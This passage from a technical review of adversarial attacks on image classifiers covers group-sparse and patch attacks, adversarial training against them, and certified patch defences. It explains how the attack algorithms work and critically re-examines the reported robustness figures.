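λᵢ includes the step size. If λᵢ is 0.001, the threshold is 0.015. A value of 0.014 becomes 0, a value just above 0.015 becomes about 0.010, and a value of 0.06 shrinks only to about 0.058.

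This penalty alone would produce scattered pixels. To make them cluster, GSE updates the penalties after every step:

1. Mark every pixel that has changed in any channel with a 1 and all others with a 0.
2. Blur this map, so that pixels near a changed one get a value b between 0 and 1.
3. Where b is above zero, divide the pixel's λ by 1 + b.
4. Everywhere else, divide λ by a constant q of at most 1, which raises it or leaves it the same.

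Suppose q is 0.9 and a pixel next to a changed one has b = 0.25. If nothing else changes for ten steps, that pixel's λ falls to about 11% of its starting value and its threshold to 23%. Far from any changed pixel, λ almost triples and the threshold doubles. The attack therefore tends to change a moderately useful pixel beside the existing patch rather than a slightly more useful one across the image.

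The second phase changes only the pixels whose λ ended below its starting value. It drops the square-root penalty and minimises the classification loss plus a multiple of the perturbation's l2 norm. An outer search looks for a starting λ at which the attack succeeds.

On an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, untargeted GSE changed an average of 1,629 pixels in about eight connected clusters, while StrAttack changed 7,265 pixels in about 15 clusters. GSE was also nearly five times as fast.

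### How ATOS counts active groups

Heshmati and colleagues went back to windows that slide across the image, but replaced StrAttack's penalty on the length of the change in each group with an approximate count of the groups that contain any change. A true count has no useful gradient, so their attack, ATOS, uses a smoothed one:

r(δ) = Σ over groups of [ 1 − exp(−‖δ_G‖₂² / (2σ²)) ]

An unchanged group adds 0 to the sum, and a group whose change is much longer than σ adds almost 1. The table shows the contributions of three groups as σ shrinks.

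| Length of the change in the group | σ = 1 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.12 |
| Smoothed count (true count: 3) | 0.40 | 1.40 | 2.12 |

ATOS starts with a large σ, for which the penalty is convex and acts much like a squared l2 norm. It runs 200 gradient steps, reduces σ, usually by half, and repeats this five or ten times. The attack multiplies the penalty by σ² to keep its gradient at a steady scale. The pull on each value is then

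δⱼ · Σ over the groups containing j of exp(−‖δ_G‖₂² / (2σ²))

At a small σ, the pull of ATOS's penalty is almost zero inside strongly changed groups and acts only on weakly changed ones, so ATOS can keep important groups while removing those that contribute little. StrAttack's penalty pulls on every changed group with the same strength, however large the change.

Overlapping windows make the changed pixels cluster. On CIFAR-10, ATOS uses 4 by 4 windows that move one pixel at a time, so one changed pixel away from the image edge activates 16 windows. Changing a second pixel raises the count to 20 if it is beside the first and to 32 if it is far away. A full 4 by 4 patch activates 49 windows, compared with 256 for 16 pixels that are far apart.

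The rest of the objective is the ordinary classification loss and an optional penalty on the largest single change. At the end, ATOS rounds the image to 256 brightness levels, which sets tiny changes to zero. If the rounded image no longer fools the network, the attack starts again with more weight on the classification loss.

Heshmati and colleagues compared ATOS and GSE on 1,000 images and an undefended ResNet-152. Untargeted ATOS changed more pixels on average than GSE, 666 compared with 558, but its changes fell in fewer 8 by 8 pixel windows, 998 compared with 1,392, counting overlapping windows spaced one pixel apart. Some of their other window counts look wrong. For a vision transformer, they report averages of 860 changed pixels and 860 changed windows, but a patch away from the image's edges always touches more windows than it has pixels.

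### Rerunning other people's attacks

The papers report different success rates for the earlier attacks. The table gives these rates, in percent, on undefended CIFAR-10 networks. The original results are for targeted attacks and the reruns are for untargeted ones, which should be easier.

| Attack | Original paper | Rerun by Sadiku and colleagues | Rerun by Heshmati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
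| StrAttack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Homotopy, group version | 100 | 100 | 63 |
| FWnucl | – | 94.6 | 78.9 |
| GSE | 100 | – | 98.6 |

Reported results conflict most for the homotopy attack. Its published algorithm keeps lowering the sparsity penalty until the attack succeeds, so a success rate of 63% means either that someone stopped it early or that it found nothing within the limit on each value. A tighter limit may partly explain the difference, because the largest change averaged 0.029 in the rerun by Heshmati and colleagues and 0.047 in the original. But for the hardest target classes, the rerun succeeded on only 51% of images with an average largest change of 0.069, so the limit cannot fully explain the difference. The two experiments also used different networks, although both networks had an accuracy of about 80%.

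Sadiku and colleagues tested the homotopy attack on only 100 images because it took more than eight minutes per image. Two groups of researchers got the attack to work every time, and a rerun can more easily understate an attack's strength than overstate it, so the 63% probably reflects the settings of that rerun more than a weakness of the method.

### Measured results on robust networks

Sadiku and colleagues also used 10,000 ImageNet images to attack a ResNet-50 that had undergone min-max training with an l2 budget of 3. The table compares the results with those for the undefended ResNet-50.

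| Attack | Network | Success (%) | Pixels changed | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSE | Undefended | 100 | 1,629 | 1.50 |
| GSE | Min-max | 98.5 | 14,246 | 13.9 |
| StrAttack | Undefended | 100 | 7,265 | 2.31 |
| StrAttack | Min-max | 100 | 16,163 | 13.2 |
| FWnucl | Undefended | 47.4 | 13,760 | 1.81 |
| FWnucl | Min-max | 35.1 | 26,542 | 15.6 |

Sadiku and colleagues conclude that robust models struggle to defend against GSE's perturbations. The success rates alone seem to support this, but the perturbation sizes suggest otherwise. The average l2 norms are 4.4 to 5.2 times the training budget, so these attacks do not refute the network's robustness within that budget. The network was also much harder to fool than the undefended one, requiring perturbations about nine times as large for GSE and nearly six times as large for StrAttack.

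Adversarial training also made the attacks much less concentrated. GSE's average cluster grew from roughly 190 pixels to about 1,550, and its advantage over StrAttack in the number of changed pixels shrank from 78% to 12%. If GSE changes all three channels of each pixel it uses, its typical change to each channel value rose from about 5 to about 17 brightness steps out of 255. Judging the defence requires knowing how many images the attacks would have fooled within an l2 budget of 3, which cannot be determined from the table.

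In the FWnucl row, the average l2 norm is 15.6, even though Sadiku and colleagues limited the nuclear group norm to 5. A perturbation's l2 norm can never exceed its nuclear group norm, so they must have used a different limit or a different scale in this test.

Kazemi and colleagues report that their structured attacks bring an adversarially trained ImageNet network's accuracy close to zero with half the l2 distortion of attacks such as PGD. This is hard to reconcile with FWnucl's 35.1% success rate in the later test, although different limits and networks could explain much of the gap.

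An attack with half of PGD's l2 norm can still exceed the perturbation limit used in training. If PGD changes every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 4/255, the l2 norm is about 6.1. A group attack with half that norm that changes only 1% of the values must change them by about 20/255 on average, which is five times PGD's largest change. The ratio of l2 norms therefore doesn't establish whether the defence failed within its limit, because that depends on the norm it was trained for.

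### Illustrations on stronger networks

Heshmati and colleagues applied ATOS to two of the strongest ImageNet networks on RobustBench. These networks keep 58.22% and 59.56% accuracy under AutoAttack when each pixel value can change by at most 4/255. ATOS and StrAttack both had a reported success rate of 100% against the two networks.

As evidence for this, the paper shows two sample images, each attacked on both networks, once without a target and once with the hardest target. It does not say how many test images the 100% is based on, and it gives no perturbation sizes. Its tables of success rates and changed pixels cover only undefended networks. Heshmati and colleagues also say that GSE and FWnucl do not always fool the robust networks, but the table they cite covers only undefended ones.

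They write that none of the attacks remained invisible, because they had relaxed the constraints to get the highest success rate. The 100% success rate does not conflict with the AutoAttack figures, because the changes had no fixed limit. No group attack can beat the best unrestricted attack within the same limit, so one that fooled these networks on every image within 4/255 would be a major result, because it would show that AutoAttack had missed more than half of the vulnerable images.

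### An attack built from wave patterns

*Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack structured in space and frequency. The attack uses a Gabor frame, a collection of wave patterns that fade out towards their edges, repeated at many positions and several frequencies. There are more patterns than pixels, so they overlap and partly duplicate one another.

The attack measures a perturbation by how strongly it matches each pattern and gives less weight to patterns that duplicate many others. This produces a single matrix M, and the attacker may use any perturbation with

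δᵀMδ ≤ ε²

These perturbations form an ellipsoid, which is longer in some directions than others. The attack works like PGD, but each step multiplies the gradient by the inverse of M, which favours the long directions. When a step leaves the ellipsoid, the attack multiplies the perturbation by (I + 2λM)⁻¹, with λ just large enough to bring it back. If M has the value 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, and λ is 0.5, this keeps 20% of the perturbation in the first direction and 80% in the second.

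Kouni and colleagues mainly tested transfer, building adversarial examples on one network and trying them on others. The table gives average success rates, in percent, between different RobustBench networks. F-PGD is a version of PGD that manipulates the frequencies of the whole image. The budgets for AutoAttack and F-PGD are l-infinity limits, and the Gabor attack's budgets are matched to them.

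| Attack | ImageNet, 4/255 | ImageNet, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor frame | 63.4 | 63.5 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| AutoAttack | 30.9 | 41.6 | 44.4 | 64.9 |
| F-PGD | 32.1 | 39.7 | 46.0 | 58.5 |

### What matching by volume does

Kouni and colleagues compare an ellipsoid with an l-infinity limit by choosing the ellipsoid's size so that the two sets of perturbations have the same volume. Equal volume does not make the two attackers equally powerful, as a simpler case shows. One colour channel of a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 values, so an l-infinity limit of 4/255 confines the perturbation to a cube in 50,176 dimensions. An l2 ball with the same volume has a radius of about 1.70.

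A perturbation drawn at random from that ball exceeds 4/255 at roughly 2,000 of the values. An attacker who chooses the perturbation can use the radius of 1.70 to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change a 10 by 10 block by 43 brightness steps, more than ten times the l-infinity limit. The ball also excludes most of the cube, because moving every value by 4/255 gives an l2 norm of 3.5. Neither set contains the other, so the guarantee that holds for group attacks within an l-infinity budget does not apply.

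An ellipsoid can favour the attacker even more, because its volume depends on the product of its axis lengths. If 1,000 of the 50,176 axes become ten times as long, shrinking the others by less than 5% keeps the volume the same. In the example, the attacker could then reach a distance of 17 in any of the 1,000 directions, which is enough to change every value in the channel by about 19 steps. If many networks are sensitive to those directions, the attacker has a much larger effective budget despite the equal volume.

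Doubling the budget raised AutoAttack's transfer rate on ImageNet by about 11 points, but the Gabor attack's by only 0.1 points. On CIFAR-100, the Gabor attack's rate fell slightly. A larger budget should help an attack that is limited by its budget, so the original budget was probably already more than the Gabor attack needed.

The leaderboard also suggests that the Gabor examples exceeded the 4/255 limit. With full access and that limit, AutoAttack leaves the robust ImageNet networks there with an average accuracy of about 47%, an error rate of about 53%. The Gabor examples fooled networks they were not made for on 63.4% of images. To do this within 4/255, they would have had to outperform AutoAttack without access to the network under attack, which is much less likely. Kouni and colleagues judge visibility by structural similarity, a score that compares local patterns in two images, and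 do not report the largest pixel change.

AutoAttack is also a weak baseline for transfer. It tests one network at a time and is not designed to push an image further once the label has changed. Carlini and Wagner had already found that examples that barely cross the first network's boundary transfer poorly. A fairer comparison would use an attack designed for transfer and limit both the largest change and the frame norm during the search. Until that comparison is made, the 63.4% is good evidence that robust networks share weaknesses to this kind of pattern, but not that their training failed against changes within the limit it used.

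### Errors or explanations?

Successful perturbations often look like noise on ordinary networks, but tend to look like parts of the target class on robust ones. Heshmati and colleagues therefore propose reading ATOS's visible changes as counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to be different in the image for the network to choose another label. In one of their samples, the untargeted attack makes both networks label a picture of a slug "snail", but it changes the picture differently for each. These changes may indicate what each network treats as typical of a snail.

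If the altered image actually shows a snail, the network has not made an error. An attack success rate that counts such images overstates the network's weakness. This concern grows with the size of the perturbation, so it applies especially to tests that do not limit that size.

A change can be visible without altering what the image shows. A person would still recognise a slug with a bright patch on its back, so a network that called it a vacuum cleaner would be wrong. StrAttack's result for the slug image is an example. Heshmati and colleagues report that StrAttack fooled the network, but that its changes were not always meaningful. Even if another attack changes the label through meaningful changes to the image, the network may still be vulnerable to changes that have no meaning to a person.

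The interpretability score used in several of these papers cannot show whether the altered images are errors or explanations, because it measures how much of the perturbation falls on pixels to which the network itself is sensitive. Heshmati and colleagues find high scores for ATOS even on ordinary networks, where they say the changes mean little to a human eye. A better test would show the altered images to people who do not know the original labels. An image would count as an error if people still assigned it to the original class, and as an explanation if they assigned it to the network's new class.

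## Training on sparse and group perturbations, 2018 to 2026

Most of the robust networks tested so far were trained on small changes to the whole image, not on group attacks, so their failures against concentrated changes do not show that adversarial training is useless against such attacks. The StrAttack team's retraining test is also inconclusive because it used a stored batch of examples. Later researchers trained networks on newly generated rectangles, patches and scattered pixels, and these networks resist such changes far better than ordinary ones. But the worst sparse perturbation is hard to find, and some of these networks turned out to be much weaker than the first tests suggested.

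### Why the inner search is hard

Min-max training has to find a nearly worst-case perturbation at every training step. This is easier when the set of allowed perturbations is convex, meaning that anything halfway between two allowed perturbations is also allowed. Limits on the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms have this property, but a limit on the number of changed pixels or pixel groups does not. Suppose the attacker may change one pixel. Raising either pixel A or pixel B by 0.8 is allowed, but the perturbation halfway between these two raises both pixels by 0.4, which breaks the limit.

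Ordinary projected gradient descent works poorly on such a set. Suppose the attack has already changed pixel A by 0.6, and the gradient is now larger at pixel B. One step adds 0.1 to A and 0.3 to B. To get back to one changed pixel, the attack keeps the larger change, A's 0.7, and resets B's change to zero. The next step does the same, so B never replaces A, even if changing B would work better. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, report that PGD0, an attack of this type, very often gets stuck in this way.

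Trying every combination works only for the simplest group attacks. A 7 by 7 square fits into a 32 by 32 image in 676 positions, few enough for a program to check one by one. StrAttack's average perturbation on CIFAR-10 would fill about 41 of 256 blocks, and there are more than 10⁴⁷ ways to choose those blocks.

### Training on several norms at once

One way around the problem is to train on a convex budget that includes some concentrated changes. An l1 budget of 12 on CIFAR-10 covers every change to a single 2 by 2 block. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) trained networks on this budget together with an l2 and an l-infinity budget.

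The simplest way to train against l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks together is to run each attack separately and train on the most damaging result, or on all three. Maini and colleagues combined the three attacks into one. At each iteration, their method takes a step in each norm from the current perturbation, projects each result back within that norm's limit, and keeps the one with the highest loss. The table shows accuracy in percent on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every attack in all three norms.

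| Training | Unaltered | l-infinity, 0.03 | l2, 0.5 | l1, 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| l1 only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Worst of three separate attacks | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| All three separate attacks | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Combined attack | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

Compared with l-infinity training, the combined method lost about 3 points of accuracy against l-infinity attacks and gained 37 against l1 attacks. If the 53.0% l1 figure is correct, the network withstands any change confined to one 2 by 2 block on at least 53% of images. Maini and colleagues did not run a group attack, and the guarantee does not cover two blocks, because turning two blocks from black to white takes an l1 norm of 24, which exceeds the limit they tested.

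The network trained only on l1 attacks performed poorly even against l1 attacks. It resisted the gradient-based l1 attack used in its training reasonably well, but not gradient-free attacks. On MNIST, networks trained with the two simpler ways of combining norms had the same weakness. This gradient masking recurs in training on sparse perturbations.

### Rectangles anywhere in the image

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, trained classifiers directly on a simple group attack in which the attacker places one rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and chooses its contents. They wanted to protect against patterned eyeglass frames and stickers on road signs, which change a small area a lot.

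Finding the worst rectangle exactly would require running projected gradient descent at every position. With 676 positions and 30 steps at each, that is 20,280 gradient calculations per image. Wu and colleagues instead slide a plain grey rectangle across the image, note where it raises the loss most, and run projected gradient descent only there. A faster version checks only a few positions where the gradient is large. This search can miss the worst case, because the position where a grey rectangle raises the loss most may not be the position where an optimized pattern does.

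The tests used digitally simulated versions of published physical attacks. Against strong sticker attacks on stop signs, the best network trained on l-infinity perturbations was less than 50% accurate. A network trained on 7 by 7 squares, about 5% of the image, kept more than 90% accuracy with the full search over positions and about 85% with the faster search. It still recognised every unaltered stop sign, and its accuracy on traffic signs in general was about 95%, down from 98.7%.

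Training on rectangles also helped against eyeglass frames, which are not rectangular, so the protection extends somewhat beyond the trained shape. Both tests were small, one using 40 stop signs and the other the faces of ten people. Both attacks also fix the altered area in advance, which makes them easier to resist than attacks that can search for the weakest spot.

### Groups that run across images

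The groups in group-structured adversarial training differ from those in StrAttack, so it is a less obvious defence against that attack than its name suggests. Farnia and colleagues penalise the attacker for changing different pixels in different images of a batch. They compute the l2 norm of each pixel's changes across the batch, then sum these norms over all pixels.

Suppose an attacker changes one pixel by 0.1 in each of four images. The penalty is √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2 if it is the same pixel every time, and 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 if it is a different pixel each time. The attacker therefore prefers to change the same few pixels in every image, and these pixels need not be neighbours. Farnia and colleagues had biology in mind, where a change of cell type shifts the activity of the same few genes in every sample.

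The training alternates between gradient steps for the network's weights and ADMM steps for the perturbations. StrAttack also uses ADMM and sums l2 norms, so adapting the training method to blocks within one image might require a fairly small change.

### How Sparse-PGD searches

Zhong and Liu built an attack that handles the limit on changed pixels directly and is fast enough to run during training. Like perturbation factorization, Sparse-PGD writes the perturbation as a product of on-off switches and sizes, δ = p · m. The switches form the mask m, and p contains a tentative change for every pixel, whether or not the mask selects it. The attack also keeps a score for each pixel. With a budget of k pixels, each round goes as follows:

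1. Set the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores and to 0 elsewhere.
2. Calculate the loss and its gradient for the image x + p · m.
3. Move the values in p by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, and keep every pixel between black and white.
4. Move the scores in the direction that should raise the loss.
5. If the attack has not succeeded and the mask has stayed the same for three rounds, replace the scores with random ones.

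The scores solve the problem of pixels A and B by keeping B's progress from one round to the next, whereas PGD0 discards it after every step. If A's score stays at 0.6 while B's starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.1 each round, B overtakes A in the fourth round.

Zhong and Liu measured what each part of the attack contributes by testing it on a CIFAR-10 network trained against l1 perturbations. The network classified 49.4% of images correctly under a basic version of PGD0. Splitting the perturbation into values and a mask weakened the attack, raising accuracy to 58.0%. Adding the scores lowered accuracy to 33.9%, and then adding the random replacements lowered it to 18.1%.

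The structured version scores each possible position of a group instead of each pixel. A 32 by 32 image has 900 possible positions for a 3 by 3 patch. The attack stamps a patch at each chosen position and counts overlapping pixels once. The gradient for a position is the sum of the gradients of the nine pixels under the patch. The same method works for rows, columns, letters or any other pattern. Its budget limits the number of changed groups, a limit that StrAttack's tests lacked.

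### Networks trained with Sparse-PGD

Zhong and Liu trained networks on these attacks with two methods, sAT and sTRADES. sAT uses ordinary min-max training with 20 rounds of Sparse-PGD per batch. sTRADES uses the same attack in TRADES, which also penalises the network if its output on the altered image differs from its output on the original. Both methods train with more changed pixels than the test allows. With a test budget of 20 pixels on CIFAR-10, sTRADES had a robust accuracy of 34.0% when trained with 20 changed pixels, 61.7% with 120 and 55.5% with 200.

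Zhong and Liu tested all their networks with sparse-AutoAttack, which combines two versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS. Sparse-RS is a random search that uses only the network's outputs. It changes randomly chosen pixels and keeps the changes that help the attack. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10.

| Trained on | Networks | Unaltered | 20 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 93.9 | 0.0 |
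| l-infinity, 8/255 | 4 | 84.6 to 92.4 | 5.3 to 6.7 |
| l2, 0.5 | 4 | 89.8 to 95.2 | 4.9 to 14.1 |
| l1, 12 | 2 | 76.2 to 80.7 | 16.8 to 16.9 |
| Sparse changes found by PGD0 | 2 | 77.5 to 90.0 | 2.4 to 4.5 |
| Sparse changes found by Sparse-PGD (sAT) | 1 | 84.5 | 36.2 |
| Sparse changes found by Sparse-PGD (sTRADES) | 1 | 89.8 | 61.7 |

The networks trained with PGD0 kept 56.0% and 61.1% accuracy against PGD0, a weak attack, but almost none under the stronger test.

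The next table shows robust accuracy, in percent, against group attacks under sparse-AutoAttack. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and its figures are based on 500 images.

| Dataset | Attack | Ordinary network | Trained on scattered pixels | Trained on the same kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Two 3 by 3 patches | 1.7 | 46.7 | 72.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | One 5 by 5 patch | 1.7 | 26.7 | 55.9 |
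| ImageNet-100 | One row | 5.2 | 65.8 | 76.6 |
| ImageNet-100 | Two 10 by 10 patches | 4.0 | 10.0 | 35.8 |

Training on patches raised the network's robustness against two small patches from almost none to 72.3%, and the network still classified 87.9% of unaltered images correctly. This is the best evidence so far that adversarial training can work against group attacks, although the gain was smaller on larger images.

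### Patches expose an overestimate

Zhong and Liu attribute the weaker results in the middle column to a kind of perturbation the networks had not seen in training. That explanation is incomplete, because the patches were within the networks' training budget. Two 10 by 10 patches change at most 200 pixels, and the ImageNet-100 network had trained on changes to 1,200.

When sparse-AutoAttack could change any 200 pixels, the same network appeared to have a robust accuracy of 61.2%. Two patches reduced this to 10.0%. An attacker who can change any 200 pixels can also change those two patches, so its true robust accuracy against 200 free pixels is at most 10.0%. This assumes that both tests used the same trained network, which the identical accuracy of 86.2% on unaltered images suggests. By the same reasoning, sTRADES on CIFAR-10 has a true robust accuracy of at most 46.7% against 20 free pixels,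 rather than 61.7%, because two 3 by 3 patches change at most 18 pixels.

The patch attack has fewer options than the pixel attack but is much easier to search, because it chooses two positions instead of 200. Group structure can therefore help an imperfect attacker a great deal, although it gives a perfect attacker no advantage within the same budget. Here the defence failed within the limit it was trained for, unlike in most tests of group attacks on adversarially trained networks.

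### The test of November 2026

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) retested sAT and sTRADES on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 20 pixels changed in each. It also introduced an attack called Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). The table gives the percentage of images still classified correctly.

| Attack | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-PGD, first version | 75.4 | 84.0 |
| Sparse-PGD, second version | 75.0 | 80.5 |
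| Sparse-RS | 35.2 | 61.4 |
| GRS | 34.8 | 58.0 |
| All four combined | 31.9 | 56.3 |

Sparse-RS is a far more effective attack than Sparse-PGD, even though it uses only the network's outputs and Sparse-PGD has full access to the network. Zhong and Liu had observed the same gap and called it gradient masking. Training can lower the loss by distorting the loss surface, as in one-step adversarial training. In this case, the distortion makes the gradient lead Sparse-PGD to pixels where changes don't cause errors.

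The study measured this bending by comparing, for many pixels, the gain that the gradient predicted with the true gain from changing the pixel. The rank correlation was between 0.11 and 0.28 on nine networks from RobustBench, but −0.24 on sAT and −0.17 on sTRADES. On these two networks, the pixels that a gradient attack ranks higher tend to give smaller true gains.

Large changes make such errors more likely, because the gradient gives the slope only at the current image and a pixel-sparse attack may change a pixel from black to white. For a colour pixel, the prediction can be wrong by up to 1.5 times λ, a number that measures how fast the slope changes. If the gradient predicts that a change will narrow the gap between the right label and its closest rival by 0.4, and λ is 0.5, the error can be as large as 0.75, so the change might instead widen the gap by as much as 0.35.

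GRS uses the gradient only to make suggestions. It starts with k randomly chosen pixels and repeats these steps:

1. Choose some new pixels at random, with a moderate preference for those with a high predicted gain.
2. Choose the same number of current pixels to restore, with a stronger preference for those that seem to contribute least.
3. Set each new pixel to black or white in each colour channel, according to the sign of the gradient.
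4. Run the network on the result. Keep the swap if the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit has become smaller, and undo it otherwise.

GRS does not try the same pixel again until it has accepted a swap, so a misleading gradient slows the attack but can never make the current perturbation worse. Sparse-PGD accepts every step, including those that weaken the perturbation. When GRS also accepted every step, sTRADES kept 87.2% accuracy instead of 58.0%.

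A simplified model shows why it matters that an attack keeps only improvements. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels, 50 of them are useful to the attacker, and the attack succeeds when its 20 chosen pixels include at least 10 useful ones. If the gradient contains no information, an attack that accepts every step succeeds about once in 70 million steps, while an attack that swaps pixels at random and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps.

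A longer run of an earlier version of GRS lowered the accuracy of sTRADES to 55.3%. Two patches lowered it further, to 46.7%, so even GRS probably misses many errors. The accuracy of sAT fell to only about 20% with 30 changed pixels, a quarter of the number used in training. Both networks are still far more robust than those trained on the usual norms. With 20 changed pixels, GRS lowered the accuracy of the nine RobustBench networks for CIFAR-10 to between 3.1% and 11.8%. On four l-infinity-trained ImageNet networks, changing 50 of 50,176 pixels lowered accuracy to between 4.0% and 26.4%.

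The study did not include group attacks or the networks that Zhong and Liu trained on patches. Those networks do not show the same warning sign. On the network trained on 3 by 3 patches, the gradient attack, Sparse-PGD, was stronger than random search, leaving 72.8% accuracy compared with 77.5%. This is only mildly reassuring, because random search is also the weaker patch attack on ordinary networks. On the ImageNet-100 network trained on scattered pixels, an older patch attack left 10.2% accuracy with one 14 by 14 patch, while sparse-AutoAttack left 14.6%, so sparse-AutoAttack can also miss patches that fool the network.

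Other researchers do not appear to have published tests, on a large dataset, of any network trained on fresh group-sparse attacks like StrAttack. Zhong and Liu's patch-trained networks come closest, but only Zhong and Liu seem to have published results for them, and those results do not include StrAttack, GSE or ATOS.

### What certified defences guarantee

Testing a classifier with attacks gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. A certified defence gives a lower bound by proving, for individual images, that no perturbation of a specified kind changes the predicted label.

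PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, protects classifiers against one patch of limited size. It uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one completely hides the patch wherever it is. It classifies the image under each mask and outputs the label if all the results agree. If they disagree, it takes each masked image with a minority label and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. If the label of one of these images never changes, PatchCleanser outputs that label. If they all change under some second mask, it outputs the majority label from the first round.

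The defence can certify an image if the network labels it correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker then adds a patch, a wrong minority label cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, it passes, because the image whose first mask hides the patch keeps the correct label under every second mask. The proof does not depend on what the patch contains or how the attacker designed it.

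Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *CertMask* that PatchCleanser certifies 62.1% of ImageNet images against any square patch covering 2% of the image. PatchCleanser's accuracy on unaltered images is 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the same network without the defence. Their own method needs only one round of masks and has a reported certified accuracy of 75.5%. That figure should be treated with caution, because their coverage theorems show that six masks hide each possible patch but don't show that the final vote is safe. The vote picks a label that appears exactly six times or, if there is none, the majority label. An attacker who leaves seven masked images correctly classified and gets all the others classified as one wrong label would seem to win the vote.

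The main drawback of PatchCleanser is computing time. With 36 masks, certifying one image takes 666 runs of the network, one for each mask and one for each of the 630 pairs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports this number for traffic signs. On these signs, the original defence certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of images on two networks against a patch covering 2.4% of the image, because the networks misread masked signs. Training that took the masks into account raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, but reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 0.6 and 2.4 points.

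These guarantees cover a single patch, whereas StrAttack changes dozens of separate blocks. To cover two patches in the same way, the defence would have to check every combination of up to four masks. With 36 masks, that is 66,711 combinations, and four masks together may hide too much of the image for the network to recognise it.

Other certified defences protect against a few changed pixels in any position. Randomised ablation, for example, classifies many copies of the image, each showing only a small random selection of pixels, and takes a vote. If each copy shows 50 of 1,024 pixels, an attacker who changes 5 pixels affects about 22% of the copies, so the label is safe if it had more than 72% of the votes. Changing 20 pixels affects about 64% of the copies, which is enough to overturn even a unanimous vote. Showing fewer pixels extends the guarantee to more changed pixels but makes the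 image harder to recognise. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that one earlier certified method can defend against changes to at most five pixels.
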